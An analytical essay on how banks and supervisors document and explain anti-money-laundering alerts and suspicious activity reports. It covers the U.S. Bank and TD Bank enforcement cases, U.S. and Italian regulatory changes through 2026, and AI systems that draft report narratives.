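When software raises the suspicion, the reason is often easy to find. Most monitoring still consists of basic if-then rules, as Amicelle points out in *Financial crime and surveillance*, and the rule that a transaction triggered explains the alert.

Machine-learning models make this harder. Bosma describes a bank's data scientists who used the Isolation Forest algorithm to list unusual customers. The algorithm repeatedly splits customers into groups at random and gives the highest scores to those who end up alone soonest. The department that requested the list also wanted to know why each customer was on it, so the data scientists picked out five features on which the customer differed greatly from everyone else.

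Those five features would give an investigator somewhere to start, but they may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that actually caused the output. The algorithm can single out a customer for an unusual combination, such as moderate cash takings together with moderate transfers abroad, even when neither is extreme on its own. The data scientists could have tested the explanation by giving the five features ordinary values and seeing whether the customer's score fell.

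### The readers whom writers imagine

Iafolla's tellers wrote their reports with government punishment in mind. All 40 employees gave legal or job obligations as a reason for reporting, and 26 talked at length about the risk of being fined or jailed personally. They had only a vague idea of the penalties, and two of the tellers Iafolla quotes did not know whether anyone had ever been penalized. One teller said they would report a customer even when unsure, because nothing bad would happen if the customer turned out to be innocent.

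This is the reasoning in Takáts's crying-wolf model, except that the branch employee is responding to an imagined fine. Lowering the real fine would therefore have little effect unless the tellers heard about the change and believed it. But Iafolla's study can't show how many weak reports reached the Canadian FIU, because the bank's central unit discards some of them.

British compliance staff can be similarly mistaken about the law. Menz (2023), in *It is best to say nothing at all*, interviewed compliance professionals in financial services and found that many misunderstood the offence of tipping off a customer about a report. Menz considers this a root cause of both poor reports and over-reporting, probably because staff who think they must not question a customer cannot discover an innocent explanation, and so file a report with little detail. In the café's case, a bank that made this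 mistake would never have seen the owner's invoices.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) studies a new model at a European bank, where people pictured an auditor as the reader of its explanations. Gerlings and Constantiou carried out 23 interviews in 2020 and 2021, and one of the two researchers observed the developers' daily work. The model scored each alert from 1 to 100. In one trial, the software automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' work by about 20%.

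Investigators wrote a comment describing the outcome when they closed an alert, but the software left only a score. Internal auditors and the financial supervisor could ask the bank to explain any closure, and staff knew a score would not satisfy them. A data scientist doubted that anybody could say why the model had closed some alerts and not others. A data scientist also mentioned an explanation that would be "good for auditing purposes" but of no use to investigators.

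Such an explanation is close to ritual documentation unless the auditor can use it to find mistakes. The bank also had a more direct safeguard. A dedicated team re-examined the alerts the model had closed, and could find wrong closures even if nobody could explain them.

In interviews for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), by contrast, Dutch banks said investigators were the main audience for explanations of their anti-money-laundering models. The two findings are compatible, because an investigator needs to know why an alert is open to work on it, while a closed alert may interest nobody until an auditor selects it. The supervisors in that study gave banks considerable freedom to use new methods in this area, and the difficulty of explaining complex models had not yet stopped banks from using them.

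Two regulators sometimes want incompatible reasons from the same bank. An anti-money-laundering supervisor asked one of the experts Bosma met why the bank did not give extra scrutiny to every customer with Iranian nationality. Data protection law restricts that kind of profiling, and the expert thought the two regulators were working against each other. A bank in this position may write whatever both will tolerate, even if it isn't the best description of how it searches.

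The file's readers are often colleagues. At Bosma's bank, an analyst who received an alert that the bank had reviewed before also got a form with the earlier findings, and a second employee checked completed reviews. These readers could look at the same account and catch an error, but they also depended on how the first analyst had labelled the case. She had to mark it as suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, often before anyone could tell which it was, and a specialist in terrorist financing might never see a case labelled as money laundering.

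Less is known about the people who read these reports at FIUs. For *Financial surveillance and the role of the Financial Intelligence Unit* (2023), Lagerwaard interviewed five employees of the Dutch FIU and eight from other European FIUs, but published no direct quotations. The Dutch FIU's database is a state secret, so Lagerwaard took an online course for FIU analysts to learn how they work. In 2020 the Dutch unit received 722,247 reports of unusual transactions and declared 103,947 of them suspicious, about one in seven. According to Bosma's field notes, FIUs declare a substantial number of reports suspicious only because software has matched them with police records. The bank's reasoning played no part in those decisions, which depended on a name in the report.

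### Whether explaining changed the decision

None of these researchers compared decisions made with and without written reasons, so they cannot show how often an analyst changes her mind as she writes. But they found decisions that changed because somebody had to state a reason precisely or defend it to an outsider.

Dutch officials had suggested that banks could find people travelling to fight in Syria by looking for cash withdrawals in southern Turkey. An analyst at one bank searched its records using exact criteria based on this and similar signs, and got between 20,000 and 22,000 matches. Only two were worth reporting, even though such withdrawals sound like a good reason for suspicion. Another bank tested its software supplier's rules for detecting terrorist financing, received thousands of alerts it could not use, and gave the task back to its compliance department.

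In both cases, writing the reason as a precise rule let the bank test it on data and discover that the reason was poor. This is understanding in the sense used here. But compliance officers told Bosma that the Dutch supervisor continued to audit whether banks could detect terrorist financing with such rules, which the officers considered unsuitable for the purpose. If the officers were right, the banks were maintaining the rules partly for the inspection.

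One bank trained a model on a few dozen customers whom it strongly suspected of links to terrorism, together with their contacts. An analyst reviewed the customers the model found, and a second person checked each report before it went to the FIU. The bank judged the model a success because it led to more reports in a month than the old rules did. But the bank stopped using the model in that form after consulting privacy experts and the national data protection authority, because the method used to narrow the search broke the rules on sensitive personal data.

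In this case, outsiders who could object to the bank's method made the bank stop using it. They assessed whether the method was lawful, not whether it worked. The bank's own measure was also little evidence that it worked, since a higher number of reports does not show that the customers were financing terrorism.

Gerlings and Constantiou found that a score without an explanation can also sway decisions. In a second trial, the bank they studied stopped closing alerts automatically and labelled each one high, medium or low priority. One investigator admitted that the label influenced them "quite a bit", and a member of the planning staff did not know what the scores meant. The investigator still had to write a reason for the final decision, but might not mention the label's influence. Gerlings and Constantiou recommend either hiding the score from investigators or explaining it in terms they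 recognise. The bank could learn which works better by randomly assigning investigators to one approach or the other and having a separate team re-check their decisions.

Commercial staff could also end an inquiry. An analyst told Bosma that relationship managers, who look after the bank's customers, were reluctant to ask them awkward questions. If the manager saw no cause for concern, the process typically stopped. An analyst's well-argued note would then have less effect than the opinion of a colleague with an interest in keeping the customer.

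### Supervisors who approved suspected banks

In *Inside the Compliance Puzzle*, Käll (2025) asks why supervisors sometimes found that banks suspected of involvement in money laundering were complying with the rules. The dissertation covers 1991 to 2021 and draws on archives and on interviews with people who had worked in financial supervision in Denmark, Estonia and Sweden. Käll was previously an analyst at Swedbank, one of the banks in the Baltic money laundering scandals of the 2010s.

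At first, supervisors treated money laundering as a marginal subject, and the large banks had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. This resembles Edelman's account of employers who helped define the civil rights laws they had to obey, and Käll uses the same body of theory. A supervisor who judges a bank by the bank's own idea of good controls will tend to conclude that its controls are good.

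Supervisors became more assertive after journalists exposed the scandals, and authority later moved towards the European level. Ritual compliance was therefore not permanent in these countries, but it took a public scandal to disrupt it. Käll chose three countries where supervision had gone badly wrong, so the dissertation cannot show how often a supervisor's approval is mistaken.

### U.S. Bank and the limit on alerts

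U.S. Bank, a large American bank, capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software at what its staff could handle. The café's bank would be doing the same if it raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 because its analysts had no time for more files, even though many accounts scoring 0.90 deserved attention.

Staff at U.S. Bank tested the limit by investigating a sample of transactions just below the cut-off, as though the software had flagged them. If hardly any had been suspicious, the cut-off would have been reasonable. According to the government's case, staff concluded in November 2011 that 30% to 80% of the transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the limits. WealthBriefing highlighted this sequence in its account of FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

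The tests provided what a reasons duty is supposed to provide. Anyone who read the results could see that the cut-off was wrong and which way to move it, but the people with the power to move it did not act. No SAR narrative could have given the same warning, because these customers never came up for review.

Other warnings had no more effect. In 2009 and 2010 U.S. Bank's chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote that staffing was "dangerously thin". Two holders of that post and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had warned that the limits on alerts could lead to enforcement action, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). Wachovia, another large bank, had paid $160 million in 2010 over failings that included limits on alerts. Fox had hoped enforcement orders would give other banks a "road map", but U.S. Bank's managers saw no need to change.

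Testing had revealed the failure years before the bank responded. Prosecutors said that the bank began to deal with the problem only in June 2014, after the OCC asked questions and someone inside the bank complained. In a 2015 order, the OCC criticised the bank's internal controls, training and independent testing (OCC, 2018).

FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million, the OCC announced one of $75 million, and the bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to pay $528 million to settle with federal prosecutors. These add up to $788 million, but the three received about $598 million because some of the same money was credited toward more than one of them. The prosecutors' settlement also covered the bank's dealings with a payday lender, so not all of the money was punishment for limiting alerts.

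### TD Bank and the transactions nobody monitored

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. The bank had excluded domestic payments through the automated clearing house, which carries wages and bill payments, and had also excluded most cheques.

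That comes to almost $3 trillion a year, which agrees with FinCEN's statement that "trillions of dollars" went unmonitored annually. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that the bank wilfully failed to report at about $1.5 billion, so the larger figure should not be read as the amount criminals moved. Some of the other unmonitored payments may also have been suspicious, but nobody can tell from the bank's alerts, because the system raised none for them.

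A duty to explain each decision is of little use here, because no analyst closed an alert on these payments and so there was no decision to explain. Only someone who compared the list of monitored payment types with all the types the bank handled could have noticed the gap.

Federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors raised concerns about its monitoring, but the programme remained "effectively static", in the government's words. The government called the gap "well-known" and dated it to at least 2008, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024). To keep costs down, the bank postponed or cancelled improvements.

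Written criticism had therefore failed for years to close the gap. The government's eventual case also relied on investigators, who identified money laundering networks among the bank's customers. The bank refused the government's request to keep open certain accounts connected with those networks, and this refusal counted against it in the settlement.

TD Bank agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The four agencies' separate penalties add up to nearly $3.8 billion, but the agencies credited some payments against others.

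### Records as evidence of responsibility

The warnings that managers ignored at U.S. Bank later helped the government hold one of them responsible. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN's director said subordinates and regulators had told LaFontaine the limits were "dangerous and ill-advised", according to Banking Dive.

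This matters because FinCEN's penalties in both cases were for wilful violations. A bank that misses suspicious transactions might have made an honest mistake in setting its software. But a manager who received test results showing that the threshold was wrong, and a memo about having too few staff, would find it much harder to claim that he did not know. The documents have to show what somebody knew, when, and what they did next, but they don't have to explain how the software works.

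In its case against TD Bank, the Justice Department said senior executives had repeatedly enforced a budget rule that the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". Using the bank's own phrase helped the department present the monitoring gap as a result of spending decisions rather than an oversight by technicians.

This is the best argument for keeping records that nobody reads at the time. A memo that fails to change a decision in 2009 might look like ritual documentation when it is written and become useful only years later, when an investigator with more power reads it. A reviewer who judged records only by their immediate effect would undervalue it.

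People may also avoid creating records that could become evidence. At a risk meeting Bosma attended, a legal expert worried that the bank's growing stock of data increased its liability, because others could later say that it should have known. A bank can avoid producing damaging results by never testing its threshold. Whatever its motive for ending its tests, U.S. Bank stopped producing the figures that had shown how much the limits were missing. Supervisors can reduce this temptation by treating a failure to test as an offence in itself. The OCC did something similar when it cited U.S. Bank for ineffective independent testing.

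Both cases ended in settlements, so neither fully shows how well the internal records proved responsibility. LaFontaine consented to his penalty. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied the other allegations, as ABA Banking Journal notes. No court had to weigh the incriminating documents against the rest of the files.

Enforcement cases also leave out the banks where warnings worked. If an auditor's memo had persuaded U.S. Bank to hire more analysts in 2009, there might have been no penalty and no public account of the memo. The published cases show that written warnings sometimes fail and later become evidence, but not what proportion fail. At U.S. Bank, the personal penalty came more than ten years after the first warning about staffing, too late to recover the reports the bank should have filed in the meantime.

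## What American and Italian supervisors have asked for since 2011

In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance on how banks should avoid relying on faulty models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It covered model risk management, the practices by which a bank tests, documents and limits its reliance on quantitative models. Seven months later, staff at U.S. Bank, which the OCC supervised, concluded that the bank's limit on alerts was hiding suspicious transactions. The agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026 and now ask for much less written explanation. Italy's UIF has also rewritten its instructions of May 2011, but it now asks banks to explain their reasoning more fully.

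### What the 2011 guidance demanded

Under SR 11-7, a bank had to validate its models. The validator judged a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions made sense. At the café's bank, she would have asked why a newly registered phone should suggest money laundering. She also compared the model's outputs with what later turned out to be true, a step called outcomes analysis. The bank had to keep monitoring the model as its customers and products changed.

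The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who could find a model's faults and get them fixed. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence, so they gave detailed guidance on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. They also expected documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it might fail. This was probably the closest American supervisors came to a reasons-giving requirement for the software behind an alert.

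U.S. Bank's experience suggests that influence was the hardest of these to require. Its staff did competent outcomes analysis by investigating transactions just below the cut-off, but they could not get the cut-off moved. One bank's failure in the guidance's first year is weak evidence of how well the guidance worked elsewhere.

Banks were also unsure whether the guidance applied to their monitoring software, and how strictly. In April 2021 the agencies issued a statement on models used against money laundering. According to Orrick, it dealt with how banks could categorise such systems, avoid testing them twice and update them quickly. Speed matters because launderers change their methods. Validation is meant to help people correct the model, but if every new threshold needs months of it, a bank may keep a bad threshold to avoid the work.

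Orrick also reports that banks spent heavily on regular validation and documentation, and that industry feedback and OCC comments indicated the guidance was applied more strictly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

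### The shorter text of April 2026

In 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced both SR 11-7 and the 2021 statement with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Examining a model's theory | A standard part of validation | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |
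| Outcomes analysis | Kept, with detailed methods | Kept, with the method left to the bank |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Documentation | Enough for a newcomer to understand the model | A two-sentence paragraph on continuity and repairs |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change to the examination of theory matters most for opaque models. A model with thousands of learned parameters may have no theory for a validator to examine, so the agencies' concession is realistic. But the substitutes differ in what they reveal. An interpretability measure such as SHAP might show that the new phone drove the café's score, and a manager could then object to that reason. Benchmarking would show only that another model also gave the café a high score, and two models that learned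 from the same past reports can make the same mistake. A bank that relied on benchmarking could follow this part of the guidance without anyone there knowing that the phone drove the score.

Outcomes analysis works well for lending, where the bank eventually learns who failed to repay. A bank seldom learns for certain who was laundering money, so a validator may have to compare a money laundering model's scores with analysts' decisions to file suspicious activity reports. If the analysts file defensively, a model that reproduces their decisions will look accurate. Tests like U.S. Bank's are more informative because analysts investigate customers the model would not have flagged, but even these tests don't establish for certain who was laundering money.

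The agencies' paragraph on documentation mentions keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and repairing models. It no longer mentions newcomers who need to understand the model. However, the agencies still expect validators to document a model's design, assumptions and choice of data.

The agencies also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The new text cites rules they adopted in 2021, which already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But a compliance officer who wants money for an independent validator will find it harder to argue that examiners expect one.

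The new definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance therefore covers the café's score of 0.91, but not a rule that flags every cash deposit above a set amount. This exclusion matters little for explaining an alert, though somebody still has to check that the rule is a good one.

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Detailed guidance might have been out of date within a year, which is a fair argument for waiting. Meanwhile, each bank decides what controls to apply to the systems that are hardest to explain. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

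### How suggestions became expectations

Bank supervisors can create a duty to give reasons without meaning to. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb," that banks file another report at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continues after they have reported it. It was trying to spare banks from filing more often. FinCEN (2025) acknowledged in its answers to frequently asked questions that banks had come to treat the suggestion as a requirement or expectation that they separately review each customer they had reported.

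If the café's bank followed this practice and filed its report on 22 May, it would review the account again after 20 August and file any further report by 19 September. It might do this even if the owner had stopped depositing cash in June. In *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley* (2025), the Treasury official responsible for FinCEN told compliance staff that such reviews took a lot of time and did not lead to valuable reports. The following month, FinCEN and the banking agencies said that banks do not have to conduct them. A bank can rely on its ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity.

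Much the same happened with decisions not to file a suspicious activity report. In 2006 FinCEN encouraged but did not require banks to document these decisions. The FFIEC then advised examiners that banks should record a specific reason, and by 2025 banks were telling Hurley that examiners expected more and more documentation. FinCEN removed that expectation in its answers that October.

One likely cause is that an examiner can't easily tell a bank that had a good reason to ignore a suggestion from one that was careless. A bank that follows every suggestion avoids having to defend its choices, and once most banks do so, the others look lax. Suggestions can then become requirements without anyone deciding that they should, so no one has to show that supervisors would learn anything from them.

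Hurley defended dropping the notes by saying that every hour spent documenting a decision not to file is "an hour not spent protecting Americans". That is true only if the notes don't help anyone find mistakes. An auditor can use them to see why an analyst believed the café owner's invoices, and the experiments on accountability suggest that writing before deciding can make people think harder. Supervisors could have asked for full reasons in a small random sample of closed alerts, which would have kept some of this benefit while taking analysts much less time.

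Banks may also keep writing the notes. The agencies said only that banks don't have to, and a bank's lawyers may want a record in case a customer it cleared turns out to be a criminal.

### Judging programmes by their results

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a much larger change, to the rules for banks' entire anti-money-laundering programmes. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), supervision and enforcement should focus on whether a programme is effective, not on "mere technical compliance".

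FinCEN would separate the design of a programme from its operation. To establish a programme, a bank would need the four basic parts that the 1992 statute lists, with its compliance officer based in the United States. Once a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only for a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain it. Banking supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action of their own.

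This distinction would probably not have protected TD Bank, which left most of its transaction volume unmonitored. FinCEN could call that a flaw in design or a systemic failure in operation. The effect on U.S. Bank is harder to predict. FinCEN wants independent testers to use objective criteria rather than substitute their own judgement for the bank's. The tests below U.S. Bank's threshold would easily meet that standard. A warning that staffing was "dangerously thin" looks more like a judgement, though FinCEN wants testers to consider whether the bank has given the programme enough resources.

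The proposal requires a way to tell whether a programme is effective. Hurley suggested measuring how well a bank reports what law enforcement needs and how rarely it misses what it should have caught. He then asked his audience for ideas on how to measure performance, which implies that the Treasury did not yet have a satisfactory method. The FTA (2026), a trade association for financial technology companies, supported modernisation but asked the agencies to explain what counts as effective in practice.

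The choice of measure would affect how banks behave. Suppose a bank files 1,000 reports a year and investigators use 50 of them, or 5%. If the bank stops filing the 600 weakest, including 10 that investigators would have used, the share used rises to 10%, but investigators lose 10 leads. Hurley's second measure is meant to catch this, but nobody can count the missed customers without investigating some whom the bank did not report. Even the first measure would need new records, because the Justice Department had not collected the statistics on use that Congress asked for.

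FinCEN would also consider whether a bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. But it also says it shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk management to anti-money-laundering programmes. A bank could gain credit for adopting a complex model while facing less pressure to explain it. That might be a good exchange if the bank had to prove that the model found more criminals, so the missing measure matters here too.

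Some of the paperwork would stay or grow. Every covered institution would need a documented process for assessing its risks, which existing rules do not uniformly require. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, says an effectiveness standard arguably replaces clearer rule-based benchmarks. If banks cannot tell what counts as effective, they may write long risk assessments to protect themselves, much as they wrote notes on closed alerts. The FTA asked for protections for good-faith decisions to appear in the rule itself, not just in its preamble. That request makes sense because examiners have been reinterpreting informal statements for 25 years.

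FinCEN had not issued a final version of the rule by early December. The OCC and two other agencies made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If FinCEN keeps to its proposal, the rule would take effect 12 months after it is issued, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026), so examiners would work under the existing rule until at least the end of 2027.

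### Permission to talk to the customer

Banks had also interpreted the secrecy rule for suspicious activity reports (SARs) too broadly. When the banking agencies sought comment in June 2025 on how to reduce payment fraud, some respondents asked what staff could say to a customer whose transactions might lead to a SAR. The agencies and FinCEN answered in a joint statement on 2 September 2026. It left the rule unchanged but listed conversations that the rule normally allows, such as warning a customer that she may be unknowingly moving money for criminals.

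The statement allows banks to explain themselves but does not require them to. It could still improve decisions if it clears up the kind of misunderstanding Menz found among compliance staff in Britain. Morrison Foerster reads the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming.

The agencies also had a political reason for the statement, which they linked to a 2025 executive order on "fair banking". The order responded to complaints that banks were closing accounts because of customers' views or lawful but unpopular businesses. Explaining a closure might reassure a customer that neither was the cause, but it gives the agencies no new information about how banks decide.

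### Italy asks for reasoning and gives a response

The UIF's new instructions, issued on 18 December 2025, took effect on 1 July 2026, as UIF (2026) had announced. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Anti-money laudering* (2026), they rule out automatic and purely precautionary reporting. A transaction above a numerical threshold, bad publicity about a customer or a request for information from the authorities is not enough on its own to justify a report. The bank must assess the anomaly against what it knows about the customer.

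Italian banks may use AI to find anomalies if the system relies on objective, verifiable data and a person checks the results. If a bank's software scored the café at 0.91, the bank would therefore have to look into the account before reporting it. The bank may not outsource the decision to report.

The UIF has also tried to prevent boilerplate. A bank can't just cite one of the UIF's official warning signs or fill in a standard template. It has to explain its reasoning step by step, so a vague phrase about the customer's profile should no longer be enough. Whether this works depends on how strictly the UIF reads the reports, and a bank could still write a longer template that sounds like reasoning.

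When an Italian bank decides not to report, the UIF encourages it to record its reasons, even briefly, so that somebody can check them later. FinCEN took almost exactly this position in 2006. American experience suggests that Italian examiners could also come to expect these records, unless the UIF regularly repeats that a brief note is enough.

The larger difference from the United States is the feedback banks receive. At least every six months, the UIF will tell each institution which of its reports had too little risk to support a suspicion and which the UIF classed as low-risk. Institutions must use this feedback to improve their procedures. An analyst could look up the reasons she gave in the rejected cases and find, for example, that round-number transfers rarely persuaded the UIF. This would help her test her reasons, to the extent that the UIF's ratings are right.

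Institutions that file many reports also receive a yearly summary. In a June speech, *Presentazione del Direttore dell’Unità di Informazione Finanziaria per l’Italia* (2026), the UIF's director said it had sent new feedback forms a couple of months earlier to firms that filed at least 100 reports in the first half of 2025. Some firms were therefore getting comments on reports more than a year old.

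The director warned that uncritical use of automated models, including AI, could make institutions worse at spotting and interpreting new kinds of crime. The UIF had already taken steps with some institutions to improve the quality of their reports. The UIF itself uses AI for research and has begun testing it for tasks such as classifying reports and drafting text.

The UIF received about 162,000 reports in 2025, 11.5% more than in 2024. The financial police's specialist currency unit returned about 44,400 positive responses to reports analysed in those two years, or roughly one for every seven reports received. The UIF had rated about 84% of the reports with positive responses as high or medium-high risk. This suggests that the UIF and the police largely agreed, though the police may have paid more attention to reports with high ratings. All these figures predate the new instructions, so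 they can't show whether asking for fuller reasoning has helped.

### Why the American agencies retreated

American officials say they are cutting paperwork because it did not help. Hurley said regulatory pressure had produced more and more reports of little use, and that he wanted to remove examiners' incentives to "protect themselves with paper". Jenner & Block's *A Practitioner's Guide to FinCEN's New AML/CFT Rules* notes that the Treasury Secretary has publicly attacked a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". The firm considers the official account of the proposal "not wrong" but incomplete.

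Officials of both parties had accepted part of the industry's criticism before the current retreat. FinCEN asked in September 2020 how to make programmes more effective and received 111 comments, many of them supportive. Some said that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to direct resources to the worst risks. Congress changed the law soon afterwards, and FinCEN proposed another version of the programme rule under President Biden in 2024. SIFMA (2024), which represents securities firms and banks, responded that firms should be able to try new methods without receiving bad examination results if those methods failed.

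Officials have not produced a test of whether the paperwork was useful. Neither Hurley's speech nor the 2025 answers refers to a study of whether examiners learned anything from closure notes or follow-up reviews. For the model guidance, the agencies cite supervisory experience, changes in technology and industry feedback. Supervisors may well have learned from experience that much of the paperwork was useless, but the industry had to pay for it and would have wanted less of it even if it was useful.

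Other decisions are easier to explain as deregulation. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster. The agency had already postponed anti-money-laundering rules for investment advisers from 2026 to 2028. In November it proposed changing how often banks must collect information about the owners of business accounts (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). A company's report of its owners lists people rather than explaining a decision, so finding that written reasons were uninformative would not alone justify abolishing it.

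Critics concentrate on these wider cuts. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, describes "backsliding" in its *FACT Sheet* and accuses the administration of gutting the law on company ownership. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other international bodies concluded that the United States was falling short. The gaps are in company transparency and the regulation of professionals outside the financial sector, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026).

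That verdict supports the critics on ownership but offers little evidence about documentation in banks. The evaluation covers the country's position at the time of a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), before the new model guidance and the proposed programme rule. FATF published its evaluation of Italy in April. The UIF director described it as favourable and said its main recommendation was also about supervision outside the financial sector.

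The government still punishes banks. FinCEN fined the broker-dealer UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations, and Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine in October (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*). With large fines and lighter documentation requirements, banks could still have the incentive to over-report that Takáts described, while having to explain less about why they close alerts.

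Both motives probably contributed, and the best evidence of which mattered more is what the agencies put in place of the paperwork. If supervisors had found closure notes uninformative, they would still have needed to know whether banks were closing the wrong alerts, and could have required banks to re-investigate a sample. Instead, they kept outcomes analysis in guidance that banks may decline to follow, and FinCEN proposed to judge effectiveness before settling how to measure it. The agencies' retreat from paperwork is therefore weak evidence that written reasons cannot inform supervisors. The 90-day reviews are better evidence of a different failure. They began as an informal suggestion and lasted until 2025 without any published check on whether investigators used the results.

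## Reasons written by AI systems

The American agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 model guidance. A bank might use generative AI only to draft the narrative about a customer whom an analyst has decided to report, or it might let a model decide whether to report the customer and then explain the decision. An examiner can check a drafted narrative against the bank's records. A model's account of its own decision is harder to check, because every fact in it can be correct even if the model decided on other grounds.

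### From alert to draft

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that drafts SAR narratives. They had also tried giving the case data directly to large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 handled simple cases. When a case had several suspects and a long transaction history, the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told to add nothing. Investigators then spent as much time checking and correcting the drafts as the drafts had saved. Those models are now old, and current ones probably invent less.

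Co-Investigator AI divides the work among several programs. For the café, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. A program turns the alert, the account history and the customer's records into structured summaries.
2. A privacy filter hides the owner's name and other sensitive details before any outside language model receives the data.
3. A classifier looks for warning signs, such as unusual payments, and estimates how likely each type of crime is.
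4. A planning program uses those estimates to choose specialised programs, perhaps one that measures the speed and volume of payments and one that rates the risk of the countries involved.
5. Another program searches news reports and sanctions lists for the people and companies in the case.
6. A language model writes the draft from these results, setting out its reasoning step by step, and the filter puts the hidden names back.
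7. A checking program compares the draft with the source data and the regulator's requirements, and passes any problems to a human investigator, who edits the draft.

An investigator would still have to ask the café's owner where the cash came from before the draft could mention her wedding invoices, because none of these programs would do so.

The system also stores investigators' edits and earlier narratives for use in later drafts. This should make reports more consistent, but if one reviewer accepts a vague phrase, the system could copy it into thousands of other reports. Italy's UIF wrote its new instructions partly to stop that kind of boilerplate.

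### Scoring the drafts

Before Co-Investigator AI went into use, a scoring program compared its drafts with narratives that investigators had written. It checked the dates, amounts and names in the introduction to test whether the draft got basic facts right. For the rest of the narrative, another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how closely the draft's meaning matched the human version. This second check measured only resemblance, so a draft that repeated an investigator's mistake would score well. Naik and colleagues describe the scores as consistently high but give no figures.

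Once the system is running, the checking program compares each draft's amounts, dates, places and identities with the bank's own data. This is the design's best test of whether a draft is true, and it might have caught the contradictory deposit ranges in FinCEN's model narrative about the grocer. But the paper doesn't report how many errors the program found or missed.

The published results come from six investigators at a financial technology company, who rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved investigators around 61% of their time. This conversion is misleading because the lowest rating, 1, would count as a 20% saving and the middle rating, 3, as 60%. The investigators therefore thought the time savings were middling, and the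 paper does not report how long they took with or without a draft.

A bank could test more directly whether its checks catch false statements by planting errors. It could take 100 finished drafts, change a date in some and an account number in others, and count how many changes the checking program and the investigators caught. It could also give half its investigators a draft and the other half the raw file, then compare the two groups' speed and mistakes.

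That second experiment would also show whether a draft affects the decision to file. An analyst given a fluent draft that argues for reporting the café no longer has to write anything before deciding, so she may think less hard about the decision, as the accountability experiments suggest. She may file more often as a result, but Naik and colleagues did not study this.

### An alert that rested on no payments

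European payment providers must settle instant euro transfers within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to review them first. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a monitoring system for such transfers, tested on about 1.56 million simulated payments. The system explains an alert with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ for the score to stay below the threshold. It then uses the counterfactual to draft part of a suspicious activity report in two languages.

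Some counterfactuals refer to particular payments. For example, the system might report that the account would not have triggered an alert without two specific transfers, which an investigator can look up. Others refer to an aggregate indicator, such as the number of new recipients in a week, and do not identify any payment.

Abolfadl's program originally used the same template for both kinds. When the counterfactual concerned an aggregate indicator, there were no payments to list, so the program wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s): " with nothing after the colon. A document meant for a regulatory filing therefore implied that the alert was based on particular transactions.

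Abolfadl had to change the generator to treat the two kinds of counterfactual differently. When no payment is involved, the draft now describes the explanation as "a statement about an aggregate indicator, not about any identified transaction" and adds that the indicator alone does not identify any conduct to report.

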